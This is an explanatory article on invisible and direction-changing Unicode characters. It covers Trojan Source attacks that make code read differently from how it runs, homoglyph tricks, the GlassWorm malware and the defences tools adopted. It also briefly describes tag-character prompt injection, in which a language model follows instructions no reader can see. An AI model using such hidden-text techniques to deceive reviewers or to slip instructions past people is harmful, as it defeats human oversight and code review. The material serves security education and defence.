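# Trojan Source and invisible Unicode text: how hidden characters deceive code reviewers and instruct language models

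## What are invisible and direction-changing characters for?

Unicode is the standard that gives every character in digital text a number, from the letter A to Chinese ideographs and emoji. Most of these characters have a visible shape, but a few hundred don't. Software uses them to lay out the surrounding text, for example to set the direction of a phrase or to determine whether two Arabic letters should join. Writers of Persian, Hebrew and Hindi depend on such characters, and the emoji for the flag of Scotland contains them.

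The same characters can make the text a person approves on the screen differ from the text a program acts on in the file. In 2021 researchers at the University of Cambridge described Trojan Source, a way to use direction-changing characters so that source code looks harmless to a reviewer but does something else when it runs. In January 2024 the engineer Riley Goodside posted text that made ChatGPT follow instructions no reader could see. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, recounts the episode.

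### Code points, bytes and display

A code point is the number that Unicode gives to a character, written as U+ and hexadecimal digits. The letter A is U+0041, and the Hebrew letter tav is U+05EA. The numbers run up to U+10FFFF, which leaves room for about 1.1 million characters. Unicode 18.0 brought the number of encoded characters to 172,808, according to *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026) from the Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the standard. The range has 17 "planes" of 65,536 code points each. Almost all characters in everyday text are in the first, Plane 0.

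Files hold bytes, so software needs a rule for turning code points into bytes and back. The usual rule is UTF-8, which uses one byte for each ASCII character (the 128 letters, digits, punctuation marks and control codes of an old American standard) and two to four bytes for everything else. In hexadecimal, A becomes the single byte 41 and tav becomes D7 AA. Two other rules, UTF-16 and UTF-32, turn the same code points into different bytes. These rules also apply to invisible characters, some of which take up four bytes.

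Order is a separate matter. Goregaokar and Leroy (2025), who edit the specification of the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, the procedure for laying out text that mixes directions, explain that characters stay in memory in one logical order and that the algorithm affects only the display. They illustrate it with English sentences in which capitals stand for Arabic or Hebrew letters:

```
stored:     he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired.
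displayed:  he said "RETAW DEEN I!", and expired.
```

This sentence contains no invisible characters, and nobody has tampered with it. The software correctly displays the Arabic from right to left and the English from left to right, but it puts the exclamation mark in the wrong place. Punctuation has no direction of its own, so the algorithm infers one from the neighbouring characters. This mark sits between Arabic and English, so it takes the direction of the whole paragraph, which is left to right. It therefore appears at the right-hand end of the Arabic phrase, where an Arabic reader begins.

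This kind of rearrangement can change the apparent meaning of program code. Goregaokar and Leroy give the example `x + TAV == 1`, where a programmer has named a variable in Hebrew. A plain display shows it as `x + 1 == VAT`, so the reader thinks the code checks whether x plus 1 equals the variable, when it checks whether x plus the variable equals 1. Again, the code contains no hidden characters and the programmer has no bad intent. Goregaokar and Leroy recommend that editors lay out each name separately and keep the names in a constant order.

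### Four families

The characters that matter most here fall into four families.

| Family | Code points | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | 12 |
| Common zero-width characters | U+200B, U+200C, U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | 5 |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF, and U+180B–U+180D and U+180F for Mongolian | 260 |
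| Tag characters | U+E0001, U+E0020–U+E007F | 97 |

Bidirectional controls exist because the algorithm sometimes chooses the wrong direction for a character, as it did with the exclamation mark. The simplest fix is the right-to-left mark, U+200F, an invisible character that the algorithm treats like a Hebrew letter. Placing it after the exclamation mark puts right-to-left characters on both sides, so the phrase displays correctly as `!RETAW DEEN I`.

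A mark is not enough for nested text. A Hebrew book title inside an English sentence may itself contain the English word "java", and the software has to know where the title starts and stops. The older way to show this is a pair of controls that opens and closes an "embedding", but an embedding can affect the order of the text after it. In an example from Goregaokar and Leroy, "$19.95" follows an embedded Hebrew title but is displayed before it, because the software treats the price as part of the Hebrew. Unicode 6.3 (2013) therefore added "isolates", whose contents cannot affect the order of the text outside them. An "override" forces every character in its scope to run in one direction, including English letters, so a stored "abc" can appear as "cba". Overrides have few legitimate uses, the standard example being part numbers that mix Hebrew letters, English letters and digits. Goregaokar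 and Leroy tell writers to avoid them wherever possible because of the security risk. The effect of all these controls ends with the paragraph.

The zero-width characters control line breaks and the joining of letters. Thai and Khmer put no visible spaces between words, so a writer can insert a zero-width space, U+200B, to show where a line may break. The word joiner, U+2060, prevents a break. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, separates two letters that would otherwise connect. Persian, which uses the Arabic script, needs it in common words. In *mi-khāham*, "I want", the prefix *mi-* stands close to the verb but does not join it, and a normal space would be too wide. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, mentions that Iran's national character standard calls the non-joiner a "pseudo space".

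The zero-width joiner, U+200D, has the opposite effect to the non-joiner. In Indic scripts, the joiner gives a consonant that has lost its vowel a shortened "half-form", while the non-joiner usually keeps the consonant's full shape and a visible sign for the missing vowel. Most people in the West have encountered the joiner only in emoji. *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2026) defines a type of emoji made of two or more others with joiners between them. For example, a woman, a joiner and a laptop make one picture of a woman at a computer.

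Some invisible characters get into text by accident, so finding one is weak evidence of an attack. For example, U+FEFF often appears at the start of a file as a "byte order mark", which helps software work out the encoding. Someone who appends one file to another can leave that mark in the middle of the result, where, the Unicode Consortium warns, software may treat it as a character that forbids a line break.

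A variation selector follows a character and picks one of its possible appearances. After a symbol that exists in two styles, U+FE0E selects the plain text style and U+FE0F the colourful emoji style. Mongolian writers use selectors for particular letter shapes, and East Asian users for particular forms of an ideograph. Unicode also contains some ideographs twice, for compatibility with older standards. Normalization, which rewrites text into one standard form so that equivalent strings become identical, replaces the duplicate with the main character and loses a distinction that some users care about. A group of 1,002 sequences preserves the distinction by combining the main character with a selector, which normalization leaves unchanged. Normalization therefore can't be relied on to remove variation selectors from a text.

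Variation selectors work only in combinations that the Unicode Consortium has listed. If a combination is not listed, or the software does not support it, the base character appears as usual and the selector stays invisible, according to the Consortium's *Variation Sequences*.

### Why software draws nothing

Most of the characters in the table have a property that Unicode calls "default ignorable", which deliberately lets programs show nothing for them. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) explains why. A program that supports such a character can use it, and a program that doesn't can skip it without showing the reader an empty box. This is sensible when the skipped character could only have affected how the text looks, but it causes problems when the text also goes to a second program that reads every character.

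Freytag and colleagues wrote their proposal because outside specifications had begun planning to use variation selectors to carry unrelated data invisibly. They proposed treating certain default ignorable characters as "misplaced", including a selector with no suitable character before it and a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence. Software would show each of these as a missing glyph, the box or question mark that appears when a font lacks a character. The Consortium adopted at least part of this with version 18.0 in September 2026, when it recommended that software make improper uses of variation selectors visible, citing attacks on AI applications. The announcement covers only variation selectors, and users will see no change until the makers of browsers, fonts and editors act on the recommendation.

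Whether a character is invisible still depends on the software displaying it. Language Log put a small text file online that most browsers should show as an empty pair of square brackets, but several readers reported seeing a string of accented letters and symbols between the brackets. Another reader attributed this to software that had misidentified the file's UTF-8 encoding as an old Windows one and so drew each byte as a separate character.

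### The Tags block

That file contained twelve tag characters between the brackets, which spelled "Language Log". Subtracting E0000 from each character's code point gives its ASCII code. The first, U+E004C, becomes 4C, the code for a capital L. The block contains a copy of every printable ASCII character, including the space, plus one character for opening a tag and one for cancelling it.

*Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* (Whistler and Adams, 1999) proposed tag characters for labeling the language of a passage, for instance to tell Japanese from Chinese, whose readers expect different shapes for some of the same ideographs. Web pages could carry such labels in their markup, but plain text had nowhere to put them, and the designers of an internet protocol named ACAP needed them there. If the labels had used ordinary letters, programs could have confused them with the text. With a separate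 block of characters, programs can treat everything in the block as a label and everything else as content. The Unicode Consortium still describes tag characters as able to express "only tag values and never textual content itself".

In *For v3*, a contributor to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, recalled that the characters were deliberately put in remote Plane 14, where each takes four bytes, to hint that nobody really recommended them. They were still less bad than the ACAP designers' alternative, which was to embed language labels in malformed UTF-8.

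Hardly anyone took up the idea. The Consortium deprecated the tag characters in version 5.1 (2008), which means it advised against using them. It does not delete characters once they are encoded. The IETF retired its own document two years later. Secondary accounts disagree about some of these dates, but the standard gives the version numbers. In *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters*, Whistler, Adams and colleagues (2010) called their earlier scheme "an idea whose time never quite came" and expected any effect of the retirement on internet security to be positive.

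Emoji later gave the block a new use. A normal flag emoji consists of two special letters that spell a country code, such as GB. England, Scotland and Wales have no country codes of their own because the international standard treats the United Kingdom as one entity. The Consortium had already considered a wider scheme in *Representing Additional Types of Flags*, which would also have covered US states and Russian republics. It lifted the deprecation from all but two of the tag characters in Unicode 8.0 (2015), in anticipation of some new use, and from U+E007F, which ends a tag, in Unicode 9.0 (2016). Only U+E0001, the old language tag, remains deprecated.

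A 2016 proposal asked the Unicode Consortium to add flags for England, Scotland and Wales. The Consortium approved them, as Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* reported, and they became part of Emoji 5.0 in 2017. The flag of England consists of a black flag, U+1F3F4, followed by tag characters that spell "gbeng" and then U+E007F. The sequence takes up seven code points and 28 bytes. Because of these three flags, a program cannot simply treat every tag character as rubbish.

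Tag characters lie in Plane 14 and have official names, such as TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER N, in the Unicode Consortium's code chart. Writers on security often mistakenly call them "private use" characters. Private-use code points are those to which the Consortium promises never to give a meaning, so that companies and users can agree on their own. Apple, for example, uses one for its logo. These code points occupy U+E000 to U+F8FF and nearly all of Planes 15 and 16. Writers probably confuse the two because U+E000 and U+E0000 differ by a single zero. The mistake matters in practice because a filter that removes the private-use category lets every tag character through.

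### Tokens and prompt injection

A tokenizer prepares text for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the model a number for each one. A common English word is often one token, while a rare character may take several. The tokenizer processes the stored text, not the text as displayed, so an invisible character can still reach the model.

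Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its user or its operator, the company that runs the product. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email it has to process as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. A user who pastes in injected text might notice it if it is visible.

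## How does Trojan Source make code run differently from how it reads?

Important software projects rarely accept a change until someone has read it, and such review has stopped real attacks. In 2003, someone tried to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel with an edit as small as writing `=`, which overwrites a value, instead of `==`, which only compares it. Experienced developers noticed the edit. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson retell this case and describe how an attacker could make such an edit without it showing on the reviewer's screen.

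A version of the 2021 paper that covers more languages appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023. The attacker writes a harmful program and adds bidirectional controls that make it look harmless, without tampering with the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. In their talk slides, Boucher and Anderson compare this to an anagram, because the screen shows the same characters in a different order that spells a different program.

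### Why a comment can affect the code after it

Compilers process characters in stored order, regardless of how an editor displays them, and so do interpreters, which run source code directly. Most languages reject a control in the middle of a command as a syntax error, but nearly all accept controls in comments and strings, so an attacker can put them there. A comment is a note for human readers that the compiler skips. A string is text in quotation marks that the program handles as data, such as a name or an error message.

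The controls are dangerous because their effect can extend beyond the comment or string that contains them. The marks that end a comment in C have no special meaning in the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm. A control stays in force until a matching control closes it or the paragraph ends, and most editors treat each line as a paragraph. A control inside a comment can therefore change the displayed order of code that comes after it on the same line. A Red Hat article by a GCC compiler engineer (2022) traces the problem to this mismatch between the display rules, which work on lines and paragraphs, and the rules of C, which depend on where comments and strings begin and end.

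Boucher and Anderson's "key insight" is that an attacker can choose the control characters so that the rearranged text a reviewer sees is also a valid program. A random rearrangement would look like gibberish, and the reviewer would question it.

### Swapping blocks of text

The examples below use these names for the invisible characters:

| Name | Code point | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| [LRI] | U+2066 | Starts a left-to-right isolate |
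| [RLI] | U+2067 | Starts a right-to-left isolate |
| [PDI] | U+2069 | Ends the nearest isolate |
| [RLO] | U+202E | Starts an override that forces characters to run right to left |
| [RLM] | U+200F | Right-to-left mark, which acts like an invisible Hebrew letter |

The layout software moves an isolate as a single block, whatever is in it, so an attacker can use isolates to swap two pieces of text:

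```
stored:     [RLI][LRI]abc[PDI] [LRI]def[PDI][PDI]
displayed:  def abc
```

The outer isolate runs from right to left, so its first block, "abc", goes on the right and its second, "def", on the left. Each inner isolate runs from left to right, so the letters within each block stay in their normal order. (The paper also has a simpler example in which [RLI] alone turns "abc" into "cba". That actually takes an override, because an isolate leaves the order of English letters alone.)

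A swapped pair can be one block in a larger swap, and a block can be as small as one character. By nesting isolates this way, an attacker can produce almost any order. Four letters can be put in 22 of their 24 possible orders. Nesting can't turn "abcd" into "bdac" or "cadb", because no group of neighbouring letters stays together in either order, so there is no block to move. This hardly matters, since an attacker usually needs to move only two or three phrases.

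### Early return

A `return` statement ends the function that contains it, so nothing after it in that function runs. An attacker can make a working `return` appear on screen as part of a comment.

The example from Boucher and Anderson is a Python program for a bank. Alice has a balance of 100, and the program calls a function to subtract 50. The function starts with a docstring, a description between triple quotation marks, and the next line does the subtraction. The attack is in the docstring:

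```
stored:     ''' Subtract funds from bank account then [RLI]''' ;return
displayed:  ''' Subtract funds from bank account then return; '''
```

In stored order, the second set of quotation marks closes the docstring. It is followed by a semicolon, which separates two commands on one line in Python, and a real `return`. The [RLI] sits just inside the docstring but affects everything up to the end of the line. It reverses the displayed order of what follows, so the quotation marks appear at the far right, with `return` to their left. Because the quotation marks look the same in either direction, the result reads as a slightly clumsy description.

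With only one invisible character, the attacker leads a reviewer to expect Alice to have 50 left. But the function stops before the subtraction, so the balance stays at 100.

### Commenting-out

Commenting-out does the reverse: the screen shows working code where the file has only a comment. An attacker can use it to remove a security check that still appears to be there. In the paper's C program, a variable called `isAdmin` is false, and a message for administrators appears to depend on it. Two lines of the program contain controls, one before the message and one after it:

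```
stored:     /*[RLO] } [LRI]if (isAdmin)[PDI] [LRI] begin admins only */
displayed:  /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {

stored:     /* end admins only [RLO] { [LRI]*/
displayed:  /* end admins only */ }
```

C comments start with `/*` and end with `*/`. In the first stored line, those marks enclose everything, including the check, so the compiler skips the whole line. On the screen, the override lays out the rest of the line from right to left. The brace comes first, so it appears at the far right. The check appears to its left, and the words "begin admins only" and the closing `*/` appear to the left of the check. The comment therefore seems to end before the check. The check and the words remain readable because they are in left-to-right isolates.

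Unicode also displays paired punctuation as its mirror image in right-to-left text, so the stored `}` appears as `{`, which opens a block of code in C. The second line supplies a matching false `}` so that the reviewer doesn't see an unclosed block. The compiler ignores both braces and compiles an unconditional command to print "You are an admin."

Mirroring alone can change what a line appears to mean. *Unicode Source Code Handling*, the Unicode Consortium's guidance on displaying program text, gives an example in the language Rust (Leroy and Davis, 2024). The file contains `<<`, which shifts a number's bits to the left, making it larger. With right-to-left marks on both sides, it appears as `>>`, which makes the number smaller.

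### Stretched strings

A string can also extend further than it appears to. This JavaScript line is meant to find out whether someone has more than an ordinary user's access:

```
stored:     if (accessLevel != "user[RLO] [LRI]// Check if admin[PDI] [LRI]") {
displayed:  if (accessLevel != "user") { // Check if admin
```

The sign `!=` means "is not equal to", and `//` starts a comment. As displayed, the line compares the access level with "user" and ends with a comment. In the file, the apparent comment is inside the quotation marks, so the program compares the access level with a longer string. An ordinary user's level, "user", does not equal that string, so the program treats the user as an administrator.

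Boucher and Anderson admit that an attacker could make a comparison fail more simply, without changing the order of any characters. The attacker could put a zero-width space inside the quotation marks, or replace the Latin letter x with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

Even a few direction marks can disguise a line. Viktorin (2021), in *PEP 672*, a guide to Unicode risks in Python, gives this example:

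```
stored:     s = "x[RLM]" * 100 #    "[RLM]x" is assigned
displayed:  s = "x"    # 100 * "x" is assigned
```

In Python, `#` starts a comment, and multiplying a string repeats it. The code appears to assign a single letter to the variable `s`, but it actually assigns an x and an invisible mark, repeated 100 times for a total of 200 characters.

The right-to-left mark in this example is not among the nine controls that Boucher and Anderson list as relevant to their attack. In *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), the Rust Security Response WG tells programmers to search their files for the same nine, which would miss this mark. Leroy and Davis also give an example with no invisible characters. A loop in the language Ada appears to go from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last, but the file stores the two letters in the opposite order, so the loop never runs.

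### Twelve languages

Boucher and Anderson wrote demonstration programs in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity, a language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. They ran the Bash examples in zsh, a similar shell. All three techniques worked in all twelve languages, though some of the programs looked odd when displayed.

| Technique | Looked normal in | Needed an unusual style in |
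|---|---|---|
| Early return | Python, SQL, Assembly, Solidity | C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Bash |
| Commenting-out | All twelve | None |
| Stretched strings | The ten others | Assembly, Solidity |

Early return is awkward in C because `*/` becomes `/*` when reversed, and a reviewer may notice a comment that ends with the sign for starting one. An attacker can instead write `/*/`, which reads the same in both directions and whose last two characters still close the comment. But few programmers would write it that way, and the semicolon that ends the command also appears in an odd position.

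Some language rules made the attack harder. Python comments always run to the end of the line, so an attacker can't close one early and put code after it. Viktorin thinks this does limit the attack but doesn't make the control characters harmless. Go won't compile a program with an unused variable, so commenting out the only check that uses a variable breaks the build. Boucher and Anderson got around this by adding a line that used the variable. Rust only gave a warning.

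Before Boucher and Anderson reported the problem, only Solidity's compiler had any defence against these controls. It rejected embeddings and overrides but accepted isolates, which are enough for an attack, so the defence did not prevent the attack. C# accepted the controls even inside variable names and ignored them there, so a name with a control and the same name without it referred to the same variable.

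The attack isn't specific to Unicode. Boucher and Anderson repeated their experiments with the Chinese text standard GB18030 and the Israeli standard SI1311:2002, and got the same results.

### Editors and code hosts

Whether a reviewer sees the false version depends on the software that displays the code. In October 2021, Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in ten code editors and on three websites where programmers store and review code. In this table, "false" means the tool displayed the code as an attacker would want. A dash means the paper's table has no result.

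| Tool | Windows 10 | macOS Big Sur | Ubuntu 20.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | False | False | False |
| Atom | False | False | False |
| Eclipse | Garbled | False | False |
| Emacs | False | Underscores | False |
| Visual Studio | Garbled | False | – |
| Xcode | – | False | – |
| Vim | Garbled | Code points | Code points |
| IntelliJ | Visible controls | Visible controls | Visible controls |
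| Notepad++ | Visible controls | – | – |
| Sublime Text | Controls had no effect | Controls had no effect | Controls had no effect |
| GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab | False | False, except in Safari | False |

Six of the ten editors showed the false version on at least one system. The results for the three websites are more worrying because many projects review code there. All three showed the false version in Chrome and Firefox, and in Edge wherever Boucher and Anderson tested it. Apple's Safari displayed the text in the wrong order, but not the order the attacker intended.

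These results are from before the tools' makers responded, and several of the tools have since changed. They also show that correct support for Hebrew and Arabic can make an editor more vulnerable. Sublime Text avoided the attack by ignoring the bidirectional control characters, which an author who needs them might consider a fault.

### Look-alike letters and split comments

An attacker can also use letters that look the same but have different code points. Boucher and Anderson wrote a program with two functions that both appear to be called `sayHello`. One name has a Latin H and the other the Cyrillic letter Н. The first prints "Hello, World!" and the second "Goodbye, World!", and a reader can't tell which one the program calls. In a real attack, the second function could send each password to the attacker and then do the same job as the genuine password-handling function.

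This worked in ten of the twelve languages, all but Assembly and Solidity. The only compilers that reacted were GCC and its C++ counterpart, which stopped with an error, and Rust's, which built the program but warned that the name contained confusable letters from different scripts. Boucher and Anderson call the Rust warning a well-designed defence. GCC's error probably did not come from a check for look-alikes, because the Red Hat engineer later had to write an experimental one for GCC 12 and did not finish it in time for the release.

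To use a look-alike function, an attacker has to get both the false function and a call to it into the program. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the Trojan Source paper's website, suggests defining the function in an outside package that the target already imports. A look-alike variable is easier to use because it can do damage within a few lines. In a C example from Leroy and Davis, two nested loops appear to set every number in a table to zero. One counter is a Latin i and the other a Cyrillic і, and the command that writes the zeros uses the wrong one, so the program clears only the table's diagonal.

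Boucher and Anderson also tried to hide an invisible character in a function's name, so that a false `printf` would look exactly like the standard one. This mostly failed because every compiler and interpreter they tested gave an error, except Apple's clang, which gave a warning, and the SQL and zsh tools.

Another method came from open-source contributors after the paper's release. The attacker puts an invisible character between the `*` and the `/` that end a comment. The reader sees a normal ending, but the compiler doesn't recognise it and treats the code below as part of the comment until the next intact `*/`. In the paper's Rust example, this turns the whole body of a function into a comment. Compilers typically accept such code, according to Boucher and Anderson.

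A line break can cause the same kind of confusion. Leroy and Davis describe a C comment followed by a safety check that appears on the next line. If the character between them is U+2028, the "line separator", some editors start a new line but the compiler does not. The compiler then treats the check as part of the comment, and the program runs without it.

### Whose flaw it is

The attacks have two entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of numbered security flaws. CVE-2021-42574 covers reordering text with bidirectional controls, and CVE-2021-42694 covers look-alike letters. MITRE, which runs the catalogue, registered both as flaws in the Unicode specification.

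That choice is debatable. The algorithm displays mixed text as the standard requires, and the compilers follow the rules of their languages. The Rust Security Response WG said its compiler had no flaw and the problem was how some tools display code. According to the entry for the first flaw, reproduced in OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2021-42574*, the bidirectional specification lets applications adjust the display to avoid misleading program text. On that reading, editor makers could have prevented the trick without any change to Unicode.

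Assessments of the flaw's severity also differed. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, gave it medium priority. Canonical's record, *CVE-2021-42574* (2021), also lists a score from the US National Vulnerability Database of 8.3 out of 10, which counts as high. That score reflects the severe damage a successful attack could do, but also the attack's complexity and its need for someone else's participation.

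### What an attacker needs

Trojan Source is a threat only from attackers who can influence source code, according to *Compilers permit Unicode control and homoglyph characters* (Yarbrough, 2021), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center in the United States. It does not help them break into a computer or a code repository. Boucher and Anderson say an attacker can influence the code by proposing a change to the target program, proposing one to another program that the target depends on, or posting a code sample online and waiting for someone to copy it. Most browsers, editors and operating systems keep the control characters when text is copied, so a programmer can paste the attack into a project without knowing.

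The attacker also faces narrow limits. A bidirectional control affects only its own line and has to sit inside a comment or string there. Both the stored and the displayed text have to look like sensible code. The harmful program must also pass testing, and the bank example would fail because one test that subtracts 50 and checks the balance would expose it. A real attacker would choose something that tests seldom cover, such as a check on who may use a function.

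Syntax highlighting may still reveal the attack. Many editors colour comments differently from code, so a false comment may appear in the colour of working code. Boucher and Anderson had hoped that good highlighting would at least look strange near the control characters, but the results varied with the editor and the attack. An attacker who knows which tools a project uses can try several versions and pick the one that looks most normal.

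The cursor can also give a clue, because it usually follows the stored order and jumps around on the screen when a programmer moves along the line with the arrow keys or selects it one character at a time. Boucher and Anderson doubted that most developers reviewing a lot of code would notice odd colours or pay enough attention to a jumping cursor. This is plausible, but they did not test it on reviewers.

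The Red Hat engineer's experience supports them to some extent. The engineer tested a new GCC warning on the paper's examples and had trouble understanding the results, even though the warning had found the attack. The warning quoted the suspicious line with the control characters still in it, so the quotation was as misleading as the original.

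## What did compilers, editors and code hosts change, and what did they miss?

Boucher and Anderson kept Trojan Source secret for 99 days so that suppliers could fix their tools first. They sent the first reports on July 25, 2021, and eventually contacted nineteen companies and organisations. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a fix. Some of the others quickly dismissed the report or pointed to their legal policies. Eleven ran bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, and five of those paid an average of $2,246.40.

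Security teams tended to close a report immediately if it didn't match a well-known, easily demonstrated flaw such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Reports that named a specific product at risk got the best response. A CVE number also made a supplier more likely to read the report, but the affected supplier normally issues that number, so it was hard to get one while the supplier doubted the flaw existed. Boucher and Anderson finally got theirs from MITRE on October 18, two weeks before publication.

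The CERT Coordination Center took up the case in September and gave suppliers a private discussion board. In October, Boucher and Anderson wrote to a mailing list that reaches the security teams of 21 operating systems. Companies that sell Linux, such as Red Hat, have the money and a commercial reason to fix the free tools they ship. A Red Hat engineer worked on GCC's new warning.

GitHub searched more than a billion commits (recorded changes to code) from 2021 for bidirectional controls left open in a comment or string. It found 7,444 such commits, which led to 2,096 files that were still public. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of the results to be false positives and suspected that programming tools had inserted most of those controls by mistake. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript, a test file for a security scanner and public experiments by two recipients of the confidential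 report. Boucher and Anderson report no attack on a real project among the results. The Rust project searched the whole history of its package registry and also found no sign of an attack.

### What each tool changed

| Tool | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | New checks for controls in comments and strings | Stops the build |
| GCC | New warning, on by default | Warns, but builds the program |
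| LLVM | New checks in a separate tool, clang-tidy | Warns only those who run the tool |
| Java | None | – |
| GitHub | Banner above the file, visible code points | Warns the reader |
| Bitbucket | Visible code points | Warns the reader |
| GitLab, Visual Studio Code | Visible controls and possible look-alike letters | Warns the reader |
| Emacs | Highlighting of suspicious controls | Warns the reader |

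Rust's response was the strictest. Its new lints, which are automatic checks for suspicious code, reject any of the nine controls that appear directly in the file. A programmer who needs one in a string can write a visible escape sequence such as `\u{202E}`, which the compiler turns into the invisible character.

GCC's option `-Wbidi-chars` has three main settings. The default, `unpaired`, reports bidirectional controls that the programmer has not closed properly. The `any` setting reports every control, and `none` turns the warning off. Adding `ucn` extends the check to controls written as escape sequences. The Red Hat engineer who had found the first version of the warning as confusing as the attack also made GCC print a code such as `<U+202E>` in place of the character when it quotes the suspicious line.

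LLVM, the project behind the clang compiler, put the check in a separate tool, clang-tidy, because running it in the compiler would slow compilation. Programmers who use clang without clang-tidy therefore get no warning.

The code hosts left readers to decide whether the characters were legitimate. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) told users they could ignore the banner if they had used the characters intentionally and correctly. It advised them to find the characters by opening the file in an editor that displays them. Atlassian, the company behind Bitbucket, also highlights the characters in its other products and shows an explanation when users hover over one.

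### Unclosed controls

Boucher and Anderson call a ban on all direction controls the simplest defence and think it would be enough in most settings. But it would penalise people who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic, so they prefer to ban only controls that are still open when the comment or string ends. GCC checks for these unclosed controls by default.

This works because the three Trojan Source techniques all need a control that stays in force beyond the comment or string. If the attacker has to close the isolate in the bank example, the attack disappears:

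```
stored:     ''' Subtract funds from bank account then [RLI][PDI]''' ;return
displayed:  ''' Subtract funds from bank account then ''' ;return
```

The isolate now ends inside the docstring, so the quotation marks and the `return` are outside it and stay where they are.

Boucher and Anderson write that the rule makes it impossible to distort code outside comments and strings. This holds for isolates but not quite for the older embeddings and overrides, because numbers and punctuation just after a closed embedding can still move, as the price after the Hebrew book title did. The rule also can't catch the right-to-left mark, which has no closing character. Viktorin's example, in which an apparent single letter is a string of 200 characters, uses only such marks and passes the check. Reordering can also do harm even when confined to a string. With a closed override, a string stored as "nimda"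 looks like "admin", so a check for administrators could fail for no visible reason.

### Whose job is it?

Java's maintainers declared Trojan Source a problem for code editors and changed nothing in the language. Others who opposed compiler checks argued that a compiler's job is to compile code, not to protect programmers from every mistake. They said that programmers already have linters for that, and that leaving such checks out keeps compilers fast.

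Boucher and Anderson accept that, strictly speaking, the flaw lies in the languages and not in the compilers. They still want compilers to check for it by default, because that protects the most projects. They point out that most C compilers already warn by default about `gets`, a notoriously unsafe function for reading input.

At least for a warning, the compiler's broad coverage seems to matter more than the time the check adds. A project's contributors may read code in a dozen editors, but they usually build it with one or two compilers. GCC's developers accepted the slowdown that LLVM's refused. The Java maintainers are right, though, that the deception happens where code is displayed. Better display also helps people read code containing Hebrew that nobody has tampered with, where a compiler has nothing to report.

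### Unicode's guidance for source code

The Unicode Consortium set up a group on source code in 2021, and the group published its first draft in late 2022, according to *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS* (Honermann, 2022). The group's work became Unicode Technical Standard #55, the guidance by Leroy and Davis from which several of the earlier examples come.

Leroy and Davis mostly favor handling the problem in editors. They argue that language rules change slowly, and that a compiler shouldn't have to apply complicated rules about appearance because it often processes generated code that no person will read. They accept compiler warnings but advise against prohibiting direction controls.

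Their main remedy is for editors to display code differently from ordinary prose. An editor should divide each line into "atoms", such as a variable name, the contents of a string or the marks that end a comment. It should lay out the atoms in one constant direction and apply the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm only inside each atom. In the bank example, the text of the docstring is one atom and `return` is another, so the unclosed [RLI] does not affect `return`. The method also handles right-to-left marks and Hebrew variable names, which a ban on unclosed controls does not. Visual Studio and, since version 1.66, Visual Studio Code have adopted it, with a small difference in how they display comments.

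Code also appears in terminals, emails and error messages, where software displays it as plain text without identifying the programming language. For these cases, Leroy and Davis describe a tool that rewrites the file, removing unnecessary marks, inserting the ones that plain text display needs and closing any open controls in comments. A project can require contributors to run it.

Leroy and Davis recommend comparing names with each other, as the Rust compiler does when it warns about two confusable names in the same package. They are sceptical of highlighting every letter that resembles an ASCII one, because it would produce too many false alarms in Russian or Greek code. Programmers who write in those scripts would turn the feature off, although they are the most likely to accidentally type a letter in the wrong keyboard layout.

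For invisible characters in general, they recommend an option to display everything that Unicode classes as default ignorable, which includes far more than the direction controls. The display is only an option, and they want its symbols to be unobtrusive because some languages need these characters in ordinary words. For a variation selector, they suggest outlining the character it modifies, as Visual Studio Code already does.

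In May 2025, GitHub widened its warning to include a banner for "hidden Unicode text", which it said could cause people and programs, "especially" AI, to read code differently (GitHub, 2025). The announcement doesn't list the characters that trigger the banner.

### GlassWorm

In March 2025 the security company Aikido found packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that hid a harmful program in invisible characters (Makari, 2026, *Glassworm Is Back*). The technique became widely known that October, when Koi Security reported a worm in extensions for Visual Studio Code and named it GlassWorm. Many of the extensions were on Open VSX, an open-source marketplace. Veracode's *GlassWorm* reported at least 35,800 compromised installations.

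GlassWorm uses invisible characters to store data, not to reorder text. A byte has 256 possible values, and Unicode has 256 variation selectors apart from the Mongolian ones, so each selector can stand for one value. The first sixteen, from U+FE00, stand for 0 to 15, and the others, from U+E0100, stand for 16 to 255. For example, U+E0154 is 84 places after U+E0100, so it stands for 84 + 16 = 100, the code for the letter d.

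Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* analyzed one of the October extensions. The extension contained 6,492 invisible characters in what looked like an empty string. A decoder turned them into a JavaScript program and ran it with `eval`, which executes text as code. The program read the address of the attackers' server from notes attached to transactions on the Solana blockchain, which nobody can delete, and downloaded more software from that server. That software stole cryptocurrency and login credentials for GitHub, npm and Open VSX. The attackers could use those credentials to infect the victim's own packages and reach the people who used them.

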